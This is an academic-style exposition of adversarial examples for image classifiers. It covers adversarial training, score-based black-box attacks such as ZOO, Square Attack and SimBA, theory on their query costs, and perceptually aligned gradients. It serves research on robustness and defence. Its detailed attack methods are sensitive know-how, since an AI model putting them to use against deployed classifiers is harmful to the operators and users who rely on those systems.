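# Input gradients of adversarially trained image classifiers and the query cost of black-box attacks

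## Input gradients, adversarial training and attacks that use only scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image, returns a numerical score for each class it can tell apart, and predicts the class with the highest score. Neural networks do this well, but a very slight, carefully chosen change to the pixels can make them return a wrong class with high confidence, even though a person sees no difference between the two images. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which produces such images during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, still list it as a foundational defence.

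An adversarially trained network has a different input gradient from a normally trained one. The input gradient is the list of numbers that records how sensitive the network's output is to each pixel. An attacker who can only submit images and read the scores also needs more queries to fool an adversarially trained network. Working out whether the difference in gradients explains the extra queries requires some technical background.

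### Scores, loss and the input gradient

A network's raw scores can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights. The input gradient g is the set of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel value, with the weights held fixed. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that g picks out the pixels that affect the loss most strongly, and they found that adversarially trained networks have gradients that agree better with human perception.

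A classifier small enough to check by hand helps here. Suppose an image has three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the classifier only has to tell cats from dogs. Let its score for cat minus its score for dog be

f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃

For the image x = (0.4, 0.6, 0.2), f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.6, so the classifier predicts cat by a margin of 0.6. The gradient of f is (2, −1, 2), so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the margin by 0.02, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.01. Because f is linear, its gradient is the same at every image, unlike that of a real network.

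Softmax turns a margin of 0.6 into a probability of about 0.65 for cat. The cross-entropy loss is then 0.44, and its gradient is (−0.71, 0.35, −0.71). This is the gradient of the margin multiplied by −0.35, so the two gradients point in opposite directions, and any change that shrinks the margin raises the loss. This always holds with two classes but only roughly with a thousand. Even so, the term "input gradient" commonly covers both the gradient of the loss and the gradient of the margin.

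### How much an attacker may change

An attacker who could change an image without limit could always fool the classifier, so every experiment sets a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed, measured in some norm. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition, in which an image x′ is an adversarial example for x if the classifier gets x′ wrong, the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, and x′ is still a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1.

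Most attacks limit changes to the image using one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an L∞ budget of 0.05 lets the attacker move every value in the image by up to 0.05. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, the square root of the sum of squared changes, so a large change in one place leaves less room for changes elsewhere. Budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable. For Inception-v3, a network that takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, moving all 268,203 values by 0.05 gives an L2 distance of about 26, whereas a typical L2 budget in the *Square Attack* experiments is 5.

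In the three-pixel example, the smallest L2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary points directly opposite the gradient. The gradient has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3, so the margin falls from 0.6 to zero over a distance of 0.6 / 3 = 0.2. This quotient, the margin divided by the gradient length, is the boundary distance ρ. It is exact for a linear classifier and a first-order estimate for a network.

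Under an L∞ budget, the best attack instead shifts every pixel by the full ε in the direction that lowers the margin. With ε = 0.15, the image becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0.05), the margin falls by 0.15 × (2 + 1 + 2) = 0.75, and the prediction flips to dog. Of the eight ways to shift the three pixels up or down by ε, only this one flips the label.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used the same arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, the best L∞ perturbation of size ε shifts the score by εmn. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the change to each pixel stays too small to see. If all the weights have equal size, a perturbation with random signs typically shifts the score by only εm√n, because most of the contributions cancel. For an Inception-sized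 image √n is about 518, so the best perturbation shifts the score about five hundred times as much as a typical random one. An attacker therefore most needs to know the gradient, or at least something about it.

### Adversarial training, one step at a time

Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on adversarial examples, made with a single step along the sign of the gradient. The version that later work builds on comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote it as a min-max problem:

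minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a perturbation within the budget. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible.

One training step solves a rough version of each in turn. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and the step runs like this:

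1. Take a training image and move it to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the input gradient there, and move every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has strayed more than 8 from the original image. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been seven moves.
4. Compute the loss on the result, take its gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights to lower it.

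Steps 2 and 3 are projected gradient descent, or PGD (strictly an ascent here, since the loss goes up). Seven moves of 2 could cover a distance of 14, which is enough to reach the edge of the budget and then adjust direction along it. Each update of the weights requires seven extra gradient computations.

Step 4 may not work, because changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the exact worst case is still a valid direction for the outer problem. But its assumptions fail for real networks, which are not smooth and for which PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely instead on the observation that the adversarial loss kept falling throughout training.

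The three-pixel classifier shows how an adversarial training step changes the weights. With ε = 0.15, the worst-case image is (0.25, 0.75, 0.05), which the classifier gets wrong with a margin of −0.15. One update on that image, with an unrealistically large learning rate of 1 to make the change easy to follow, moves the weights from (2, −1, 2) to about (2.13, −0.60, 2.03) and raises the worst-case margin to 0.19. An update on the clean image gives (2.14, −0.79, 2.07) and a worst-case margin of only 0.05. The adversarial step shrinks the second weight's magnitude more because the attacker had brightened that pixel. It therefore changes the direction of the input gradient as well as the margin, and it has far more freedom to do so in a deep network.

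Below, a standard model is a network trained on clean images, and a robust model is one trained on perturbed images. The term "robust" is relative, because no such model is immune to attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. With adversarial training, its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack. Later models have improved a good deal on those figures.

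### What the attacker can see

PGD needs the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. An attacker who has the weights can mount a white-box attack. Most deployed classifiers sit behind an interface that accepts an image and returns an answer, so the attacker has to work from the answers. A score-based attack uses the scores or probabilities the interface returns, while a decision-based attack gets only the predicted label. Each submitted image is one query. Queries take time and often cost money, so experiments cap them, commonly at 10,000 per image, and count an attack as failed if it reaches the cap without succeeding.

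Some attacks need no queries. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute network, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result also fools the target. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, classifies these transfer-based attacks separately. They matter here mostly because an attacker can combine them with query-based attacks, using the substitute as a reference model to decide which directions to query.

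Decision-based attacks, which use only the top label, need far more queries than attacks that use scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard Inception-v3 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The attacks were targeted, so the network had to return one particular wrong class, and the L∞ budget was 0.05. Using all the class probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. Using only the top label, it succeeded on 90%, with a median of 2.7 million. Newer decision-based methods need far fewer queries, though *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) still cites figures of up to tens of thousands.

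Scores help attackers so much because they change before the label does. A score-based attacker typically tracks the margin between the correct class and the highest-scoring other class, and succeeds once that margin drops below zero. Some attacks try random changes and keep only those that shrink the margin, while others estimate the gradient from the scores.

### Two queries, one derivative

To learn how the margin responds to movement in some direction v, the attacker submits the image, submits it again after a small step δ along v, and divides the difference by the step:

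slope along v ≈ ( f(x + δv) − f(x) ) / δ

This finite difference approximates the directional derivative, which equals the inner product of the gradient with v. In the three-pixel example, a step of 0.01 on the first pixel raises the margin from 0.60 to 0.62, and 0.02 / 0.01 = 2 is the first entry of the gradient. One more query for each of the other two pixels recovers the full gradient, (2, −1, 2). In a real network, the step has to be small enough to limit the error from curvature, but large enough that the difference isn't lost to rounding error.

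The whole gradient for three pixels therefore takes four queries. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated the number for a real network, Inception-v3. They used a two-sided difference, which is more accurate but takes two new queries per pixel value, one on either side of the image. Inception-v3's input has 268,203 pixel values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. The ZOO attack avoids computing full gradients by updating a small batch of pixels at a time. On large images, it first looks for a coarse perturbation, for instance one of 32 × 32 pixels, and then enlarges it to full size.

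An attack can succeed with an even rougher estimate of the gradient. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took 1,000 ImageNet images and moved every pixel value once by 0.05. They used the correct sign of the gradient for a random 20% of the values and flipped a coin for the rest. More than 60% of the images were misclassified. Under a linear approximation, the coin flips cancel out and the attack raises the loss about a fifth as much as one with every sign correct. The result is evidence that a poor estimate can suffice, and at least as much evidence that the images were already close to the decision boundary.

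Most later methods therefore probe along random directions that change all the pixels at once, instead of going through the pixels one by one. They multiply each direction by the slope measured along it and average the results. The result is called a zeroth-order gradient estimate because it uses only values of the function, not derivatives. With few directions the estimate is noisy, but on average it points the right way. The targeted attack with the median of 11,550 queries works like this. That total covers many steps, yet it is about 2% of the queries ZOO would need for a single complete gradient.

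Untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network predicts any wrong class, need even fewer queries. With an L∞ budget of 0.05, the random search of Andriushchenko and colleagues failed on at most 0.3% of images for each of three standard ImageNet networks. Its successful attacks took an average of 31 to 197 queries, depending on the network. The highest average was for Inception-v3, whose input has 268,203 pixel values.

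Attacks that use only scores fool ordinary models with far fewer queries than the number of pixels suggests, but they need more queries against robust models. One proposed reason is that the gradients of ordinary models share a few directions, across images and even across networks, so the attacker searches a much smaller space. Adversarial training would then increase the number of queries by breaking up that sharing. A rival explanation, which requires no shared structure, is that images lie farther from the decision boundary of a robust model. Both explanations predict more queries, so a higher query count alone does not distinguish them. For example, adding a constant 0.6 to the three-pixel score would double the boundary distance, from 0.2 to 0.4, without changing the gradient's direction, and the attack would still need more queries.

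## Theory: what sets the number of queries

In the three-pixel example, moving the image away from the decision boundary made the attack harder, even though the gradient's direction stayed the same. A short calculation separates the effect of distance from the effect of shared directions, because each contributes its own factor to the number of queries. This idealised calculation assumes that the margin is a linear function of the pixels and that the attacker takes only one step.

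### One step on a linear margin

Take an image with d pixel values, a positive margin f(x) and a gradient g of that margin. An attacker with an L2 budget ε moves the image a distance ε in some direction. On a linear function the margin then changes by ε times the length of g times the cosine of the angle between the step and g. To bring the margin down to zero, the step has to point against g with a cosine of at least

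f(x) / (ε‖g‖) = ρ/ε

An attacker who knows g exactly can take a step with a cosine of 1, which succeeds whenever ρ is at most ε. When the boundary is close, a much smaller cosine is enough. At ρ/ε = 0.1, a step 84 degrees from the ideal direction can still flip the label.

A random guess is even further from the direction of g. For a 224 × 224 image in three colours, a common input size for ImageNet networks, d is 150,528, and the cosine between g and a random direction is typically about 1/√d, or 1/388. The attacker therefore has to use queries to estimate g. Apart from its scale, a zeroth-order estimate built from q random, mutually perpendicular directions is the projection of g onto the space they span. Its squared cosine with g is the fraction of g's squared length that lies in that space. A complete set of d perpendicular directions accounts for all of the squared length. Because the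 directions are random, each accounts for 1/d of it on average, and q of them account for q/d.

The three-pixel gradient (2, −1, 2) has a squared length of 9. Probing one pixel recovers 4/9, 1/9 or 4/9 of that squared length, depending on the pixel, for an average of 1/3. With an L2 budget of 0.4 and a boundary distance of 0.2, the attacker needs the squared cosine between its step and the gradient to be at least (0.2/0.4)² = 1/4. Only the first and third pixels meet this threshold when probed alone.

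Setting q/d equal to (ρ/ε)² gives the cost:

directions needed ≈ d (ρ/ε)²

With d = 150,528 and ρ/ε = 0.1, that is about 1,505 directions. In so many dimensions, the squared cosine varies by chance by less than 4% of its average, and about 1,620 directions would succeed roughly 98% of the time. Each direction needs one query, or two with the two-sided difference that ZOO uses, and the attacker also submits the original image and the final attempt.

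An attacker who knows nothing about g would not benefit from choosing directions more cleverly. Whatever she has measured, the rest of the gradient is equally likely to point in any direction within the dimensions she has not probed. To do better, she needs prior knowledge about where gradients lie.

### Searching a smaller space

Suppose she has some. She restricts the search to a subspace of k dimensions that contains a fraction s of the gradient's squared length, the captured share. Probing q random perpendicular directions inside the subspace finds q/k of the part that lies there, and therefore sq/k of the whole. The cost becomes

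directions needed ≈ (k/s) (ρ/ε)²

The ratio k/s replaces d as an effective dimension. A random k-dimensional subspace captures a share s = k/d of the gradient on average, so k/s equals d and restricting the search to it saves no queries. The restriction helps only if the subspace captures more than k/d of the gradient.

Because q cannot exceed k, the squared cosine is at most s, which it reaches once the attacker has probed every direction in the subspace. Success therefore requires s to be at least (ρ/ε)². The table gives the number of queries for d = 150,528.

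| Search space | Effective dimension k/s | Directions at ρ/ε = 0.1 | Directions at ρ/ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150,528 dimensions | 150,528 | about 1,505 | about 73,800 |
| k = 1,000, s = 0.1 | 10,000 | 100 | fails |
| k = 1,000, s = 0.6 | 1,667 | about 17 | about 817 |

The subspace with s = 0.1 cuts the number of queries by a factor of 15 when the boundary is close. At ρ/ε = 0.7 it is useless, because even a complete search of it reaches a cosine of only 0.32. The gradients are the same in both columns, with the same rank and captured share, and only the distance to the boundary differs. So when a good subspace stops working on a robust model, the larger distance alone could explain the failure, even if the model's gradients still share directions.

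The two explanations make different predictions about an attacker who searches all d dimensions at random. Losing the shared directions doesn't affect this attacker, who never benefited from them. In the table, the attacker's query count rises 49-fold, entirely because of distance. Losing the shared structure can at most make a subspace search take as many queries as a full search, which here means searching 1,505 directions instead of 100. A higher query count for an unstructured search is therefore evidence of greater distance, at least in this model. Few practical attacks are that unstructured, since many change square blocks of pixels or enlarge a coarse pattern, and both methods favour some directions over others.

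Distance also affects which subspace is best. Suppose the attacker can rank directions by how much of the gradient they capture. Each further direction then adds less than the one before, so k/s grows with k, and she should take the smallest subspace that clears the threshold. At the threshold s equals (ρ/ε)², and the query cost is k, the number of top-ranked directions needed to capture a fraction (ρ/ε)² of the gradient's squared length. That fraction is 1% at ρ/ε = 0.1 and 49% at 0.7. A few strong directions may therefore be plenty against a standard model but help little against a robust one, whose greater distance means the attacker needs many more directions.

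### Score scale and rounding

Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes both the length of g and the margin ten times larger. The boundary distance ρ is the margin divided by the length of g, so it stays the same, as do the labels and the number of queries the formula predicts. The length of the gradient alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a model is to attack.

This holds only if the attacker can read the exact scores, and many interfaces round them. In 150,528 dimensions, the slope along a typical random direction is about ‖g‖/388, so with a gradient of length 3 and a probing step of 0.1, the margin changes by about 0.0008. Four decimal places are enough to show that change, but if the network's scores were ten times smaller, rounding would usually hide it. The attacker could take larger probing steps, which adds error from curvature, or average more measurements, which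 takes more queries. Rounding can therefore increase the number of queries needed to attack a model with small gradients, independently of distance and shared directions.

If the probabilities are exact, the difference between the logarithms of two of them equals the difference between the two raw scores. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2018) allows for a transformation of this kind because probabilities vary so widely in size. But when a network is so confident that the probabilities of all the other classes round to zero, their logarithms are undefined, and the differences in raw scores can't be recovered this way.

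### Guarantees for subspaces

Real margins are curved, and *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves versions of the same thresholds that allow for curvature. For two-class classifiers, it defines the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of inputs that some perturbation in the subspace, of L2 length at most ε, pushes across the boundary. Its theorems therefore concern whether a successful perturbation exists in the subspace. Estimating how many queries it takes to find one still requires the probing argument above.

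In their terms, a subspace is (α, δ)-viable if the unit gradient's projection onto it has length at least α for all but a fraction δ of inputs. The captured share s is the square of that length, so when δ is small, s is at least α² for nearly all inputs.

Their first lemma covers random subspaces. For any t between 0 and √(k/d), a random subspace of k dimensions is viable with

α = √(k/d) − t and δ = 2 exp(−t²d/2)

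This result combines the rule that a random subspace keeps about k/d of the squared length with a bound on the fraction of exceptions. With k = 1,505, d = 150,528 and t = 0.01, the projection has length at least 0.09 for all but about 0.1% of inputs.

The next result concerns subspaces that an attacker builds from gradients. She averages the outer product of the unit gradient with itself over many inputs, which gives the gradient covariance, and keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to 1, and the sum of the top k, written s_k, is the average captured share of that subspace. Dohmatob and colleagues proved that for any α below √s_k the subspace is viable with

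δ = (1 − s_k) / (1 − α²)

The proof relies mainly on the fact that no input's captured share can exceed 1. If s_k is 0.6 and the attack needs a projection of length 0.7, at least 22% of inputs meet that requirement. If s_k is 0.1 and the attack needs a length of 0.1, the guarantee covers only 9% of inputs.

That last figure looks weak beside the worked example, where a share of 0.1 was more than enough. But s_k is an average, and the spread of captured shares across images also matters. An average of 0.1 could mean that one input in ten has its gradient entirely inside the subspace while the others have none of theirs there. The spread can also help the attacker, because the same average allows up to 20% of inputs to have a share of 0.49 or more. A subspace that fails on the typical image at ρ/ε = 0.7 may therefore still work on some.

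The proof uses the plain average of the outer products, but in their experiments Dohmatob and colleagues subtracted the mean gradient direction first. This can change the spectrum completely. For a linear classifier with two classes, every image predicted as cat has the same gradient direction, so the plain average over those images has one eigenvalue of 1 and the rest are 0. Subtracting the mean leaves a matrix of zeros, so the spectrum no longer shows the direction that all these images share.

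The main theorem turns viability into a fooling rate. Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance and has length at least β for all but a fraction γ of inputs. Then for any budget ε up to αβ/L,

fooling rate ≥ (share of inputs with ρ ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

On a linear function the condition would be ρ ≤ αε, the same threshold as in the one-step model. The extra factor of 2 allows for curvature, but it quadruples the captured share required. Once ρ/ε exceeds 0.5, no subspace can meet the condition, not even the full space. Dohmatob and colleagues also proved that, for convex functions, if the projection never exceeds some length α, the fooling rate is at most the share of inputs with ρ ≤ αε. This upper bound may not hold for neural networks, which are not convex in general.

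In tests on small networks with 784 inputs, the measured fooling rates stayed above the predicted lower bounds. One of these networks was trained to tell zeros from eights in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The tests confirm that the bounds hold, but give little evidence of how tight they would be for an ImageNet model with two hundred times as many inputs.

### Cheap attacks without shared directions

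Another result in the same work covers an extreme case, in which one class fills a ball of radius 1 and the data is spread evenly through it. The gradient at each point runs along the line from the centre, so gradients point in every direction equally, the gradient covariance is as flat as it can be, and no subspace is better than a random one. Dohmatob and colleagues nevertheless proved that a step of length ε in any fixed direction moves at least 1 − exp(−ε²d/8) of the points out of the ball. With d = 150,528, a step of 0.013 moves more than 95% of them across the boundary.

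The attacker needs no queries to choose that direction. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies very close to its surface, typically about 1/d away, so ρ/ε is tiny and the query cost formula gives less than one direction. Natural images are not spread evenly through a ball, so the 95% is not a forecast for a photograph classifier. But the example proves that an attack can need few queries even when the gradients share no structure. A low query count on a standard model is therefore not evidence of shared structure without a measurement of the gradients.

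### How many adversarial directions one image has

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many perpendicular perturbations of length ε can each cross the boundary from a single image. This number is different from the rank of the gradients. In the linear case, each perturbation must have a cosine of at least ρ/ε with the ideal direction, where ρ is the distance to the boundary along that direction. By Pythagoras, the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so there can be at most (ε/ρ)² such perturbations, rounded down, and never more than d. This limit can be reached by rotating k perpendicular directions until they all make the same angle with the ideal direction, which gives each a cosine of 1/√k.

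The number of adversarial directions at an image is the reciprocal of the squared distance ratio, (ε/ρ)², which gives 100 directions at ρ/ε = 0.1 and 2 at 0.7. A full-space attacker must probe roughly d divided by this number, or d(ρ/ε)², random directions. A standard model might have dozens of adversarial directions around each image and a robust model hardly any, purely because of distance.

The number of perpendicular adversarial directions at one image does not measure how much different images share directions. A linear classifier has one gradient direction for its whole dataset, yet an image very near the decision boundary can have hundreds of perpendicular adversarial directions, each partly aligned with that gradient.

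On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 5, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 perpendicular adversarial directions per image for a fully connected network, and more than 200 for the most vulnerable images. About 25 of the 44 also fooled a second, deeper network. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are more common for images, they found an average of 15 directions, of which 2 fooled the second network. The number of directions that transfer therefore depends heavily on the type of network. Random perturbations drawn from the space spanned by the directions fooled the second convolutional network 63% of the time, far more often than an average of 2 transferable directions might suggest.

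These numbers need not match the linear formula closely. For a similar fully connected network, Tramèr and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction, and (5/1.64)² is only about 9. The networks were not identical, and images very close to the boundary raise the average count much more than they lower the average distance.

### Many steps instead of one

Most real attacks take many small steps. On a linear function, an attacker who probes one direction, moves along it in proportion to the slope, and then probes the next ends up exactly where the one-step attacker does. If all her moves have the same length and she uses the scores only to choose each move's sign, she needs about π/2, or 1.57, times as many directions, which is about 2,360 in the example with ρ/ε = 0.1. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a figure of the same order for SimBA, an attack that tries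 small moves along random directions and keeps those that help. It needed as few as 1,665 random coordinates on ImageNet images with about 150,000 values, and succeeded more than 98.6% of the time. The agreement is loose at best, because 0.1 was an example and not a measurement.

How accurate does the gradient estimate have to be at each step? Tu and colleagues analysed an estimate averaged over q independent random directions and multiplied by a scaling constant b. They showed that its expected squared error is at most

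4 ( b²/d² + b²/(dq) + (b − d)²/d² ) ‖∇f‖² + ((2q + 1)/q) b²β²L²

Here ∇f is the true gradient of the function the attack minimises, β is now the size of the probing step, and L again bounds how fast the gradient changes. A small enough β makes the last term negligible. The rest is smallest at b = dq/(2q + d), which is close to q when q is much smaller than d. Tu and colleagues therefore set b equal to q. They used one random direction per step until the attack first succeeded, then used more to make the perturbation smaller.

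The bound is too loose to predict how many queries an attack needs. Even with unlimited directions, its first term falls only to 2‖∇f‖², twice the error of an estimate of zero. For a linear function, the exact error with the best scaling is a fraction 1 − q/(d + q − 1) of ‖∇f‖², which is still 0.99 at q = 1,505. Despite this large error, the estimate's cosine with the gradient is about 0.1, which is enough for the attack when the boundary is as close as ρ/ε = 0.1.

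Independent random directions overlap slightly. This hardly matters when the attacker uses a few thousand of them, but when the distance to the decision boundary is 0.7 of the perturbation budget (ρ/ε = 0.7), the attacker would need about 144,600 independent directions, compared with 73,800 perpendicular ones.

For attacks that run over many steps, Tu and colleagues cite known results on gradient-free optimisation, in which the error after T steps is of order √(d/T). The number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy then grows in proportion to d, as in the one-step model. They therefore built the perturbation in a smaller space and enlarged it, by resizing or with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them. Their attack used at least 93% fewer queries on average than ZOO, but it also replaced ZOO's pixel-by-pixel estimates with estimates along random directions,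 so the reduction can't be attributed to the smaller space alone.

On a curved function, an attacker who takes many steps can correct her course as the gradient changes, and may reach a part of the boundary that the first gradient did not point to. She can also stop as soon as the label flips, without knowing ρ. But her earlier measurements become outdated as she moves. If she uses a subspace, it has to capture the gradients along the whole path, and the share it captures there may differ from the share at the original image.

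Sometimes the gradient at the original image is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied an Inception-v3 network trained on one-step adversarial examples, a weaker form of training than PGD. A one-step attack gave the network an error rate of 26.6%. The error rate rose to 64.8% when the attacker used half the perturbation budget on a random step before taking the gradient step. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%. The decision boundary was close to the original images, but sharp curvature around them made the local gradient a poor guide to it. For a network like this, ρ is a bad estimate of the distance to the boundary, so the formula for the number of queries fails too.

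### What changes under an L∞ budget

A full L∞ step of ε on every pixel value covers an L2 distance of ε√d. The attacker gets the most from a rough gradient estimate by stepping along its signs. If the gradient is spread over many pixels and the errors in the estimate are random, taking signs keeps about 80% of the cosine. The cost is then

directions needed ≈ (π/2) (ρ/ε)²

where ρ is still an L2 distance but ε is now the L∞ budget. The number of pixels has dropped out, because a larger image has more dimensions to search but also permits a longer step. For Inception-v3, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and a boundary distance of 0.5, the formula gives about 157 directions. The distance of 0.5 is invented, so the figure does not explain the 31 to 197 queries that Andriushchenko and colleagues needed for standard ImageNet networks. It does show how an attack on 268,203 pixel values could take so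 few.

Taking signs also moves the perturbation out of the subspace the attacker was searching, so the share s of the gradient that the subspace captures no longer strictly limits the attack's success. A subspace that captures much of the gradient still helps, but the exact threshold s ≥ (ρ/ε)² applies only in the L2 case.

The count of adversarial directions carries over more neatly. In their work on ensemble training, Tramèr and colleagues constructed k perpendicular perturbations that change every pixel value by exactly ε and each raise the loss by an average of ε‖g‖₁/√k, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. They proved that no construction can do better. For a linear margin, about (ε‖g‖₁/f(x))² directions can therefore cross the boundary. Since f(x)/‖g‖₁ is the distance to the boundary in the L∞ norm (0.12 in the three-pixel example), the count is again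 a squared ratio of budget to distance. They also noted that adversarial perturbations form a cone rather than a subspace, because the zero perturbation is not adversarial.

### Lower bounds for any attacker

The cost formula describes an attacker who probes at random. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for lower bounds on the number of queries that hold for every attacker, however much computing power she has. Their attacker knows the data distribution, the correct labels and the learning algorithm, but not the training images. She submits inputs and sees only the predicted labels. She must then commit to one rule for perturbing every possible input, and she succeeds if the rule causes at least half the errors that an attacker with full knowledge of the model could cause. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries that lets her succeed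 for 99% of randomly drawn training sets.

One argument estimates the number of queries by counting the perturbation rules an attacker must choose among. Different training samples produce different decision boundaries, and a given rule works against only some of them. If no rule works against more than one in a million possible classifiers, the attacker has to choose among roughly a million rules. Each label gives her one bit of information, so she needs about 20 queries. She needs more when the decision boundary is harder to guess in advance.

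Głuch and Urbanke studied an artificial task in which the two classes lie on parallel line segments. They proved that attacking a nearest-neighbour classifier on this task takes a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training points. The position of the boundary in each place depends on the closest training points, so what the attacker learns in one place doesn't help her locate the boundary in another. Attacking a linear classifier on the same task would take only a few queries, because two points on the boundary determine the line.

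They also considered a task with two concentric spheres and a network whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In a simplified version, where the classifier's errors form a single randomly placed cap on the sphere, the attacker needs on the order of d queries. They conjectured that the network itself is at least as hard to attack. Because an ellipsoid has about d² parameters, they expected some attack to succeed with on the order of d² queries.

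Głuch and Urbanke counted label queries for a rule that covers all inputs, and their attacker can spread those queries over as many images as she likes. The d in the formula for the number of queries applies to score queries for one image, so their result does not support it. Their result is relevant here because prior knowledge can reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. An attacker whose reference model resembles the target has already narrowed down the target's possible boundaries. If adversarial training made boundaries less predictable from one model to the next, an attacker would need more queries to learn them even if distances stayed the same, but their theorems do not establish that adversarial training has this effect.

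## Visual and generative tests: why robust gradients resemble the object

To use prior knowledge about gradients, an attacker needs some idea of what they look like, which she has for robust models. Tsipras and colleagues plotted the loss gradients of standard and robust networks as images, after only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The standard networks' gradients looked like noise, while the robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features that people use to recognise the object, a property researchers call perceptual alignment. Whether an attack needs more or fewer queries because of alignment depends on why alignment arises, and on whether gradients that each follow a different image still share directions.

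### Following the gradient a long way

A single gradient picture is hard to judge, so Tsipras and colleagues also ran PGD with budgets much larger than those used in training, enough to change the image visibly. On a version of ImageNet with classes grouped into broad categories such as dog and fish, they trained against L2 perturbations of length 1 and then allowed a length of 40. On CIFAR-10 they raised the length from 0.314 to 4.7. The standard networks' adversarial examples looked like noisy copies of the original images, while the robust networks' examples took on features of another class, and a person could often have mistaken them for real images of that class.

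The robust networks' gradients can turn one recognisable animal into another, so they are still useful to an attacker. This suggests that the networks do not resist attack only by making the gradient useless, a defence that fails once the attacker finds a way around it.

Randomized smoothing can also produce this effect, as Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* A smoothed classifier averages a network's outputs over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added. Their network was a ResNet-50, a common convolutional design, trained on noisy ImageNet photographs. At each step they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies and changed the image to raise the score of a chosen class, up to a total L2 distance of 40. The resulting images resembled the chosen class, as they did for an adversarially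 trained network. Strong noise tended to produce one coherent object, while weak noise scattered fragments of the object over the image.

Kaur and colleagues also generated pictures of a given class from blurry random images. The pictures were recognisable but often incoherent. For example, a solar dish might be made of several overlapping dishes. Averaging 20 gradients removes some noise by itself, so the smoothed network's cleaner gradients may come partly from the averaging rather than its training.

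A network does not have to be very robust for its gradients to resemble the object. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained CIFAR-10 networks against L∞ budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Judged by eye, the gradients followed the image in all four. Under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 8, the network trained at 8 kept an accuracy of 47.4%, but the one trained at 1 kept only 4.5%. Weakly robust networks like the one trained at 1 would help separate the two explanations of query cost, because their gradients look aligned while many images still lie close to the boundary.

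### Measuring alignment as an angle

In *Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training*, Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen (2020) proposed a numerical measure of alignment, so that models can be compared without judging pictures by eye. For each image, they took the incorrect class with the nearest decision boundary and found the shortest change that would turn the image into a real member of that class. Alignment is the cosine between this change and the gradient of the score difference (nearest class minus correct class).

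Their theory ties this cosine directly to distance. Take two images of different classes on either side of a flat boundary. The line between them has to cover both images' distances to the boundary, measured at right angles to it, so

ρ₁ + ρ₂ = (distance between the images) × (cosine between that line and the gradient)

The data fix the distance between two natural images, so under these assumptions a model can gain alignment only by moving the boundary away from the images. Greater alignment and greater boundary distance are then the same change, so alignment can't explain query cost as an alternative to distance.

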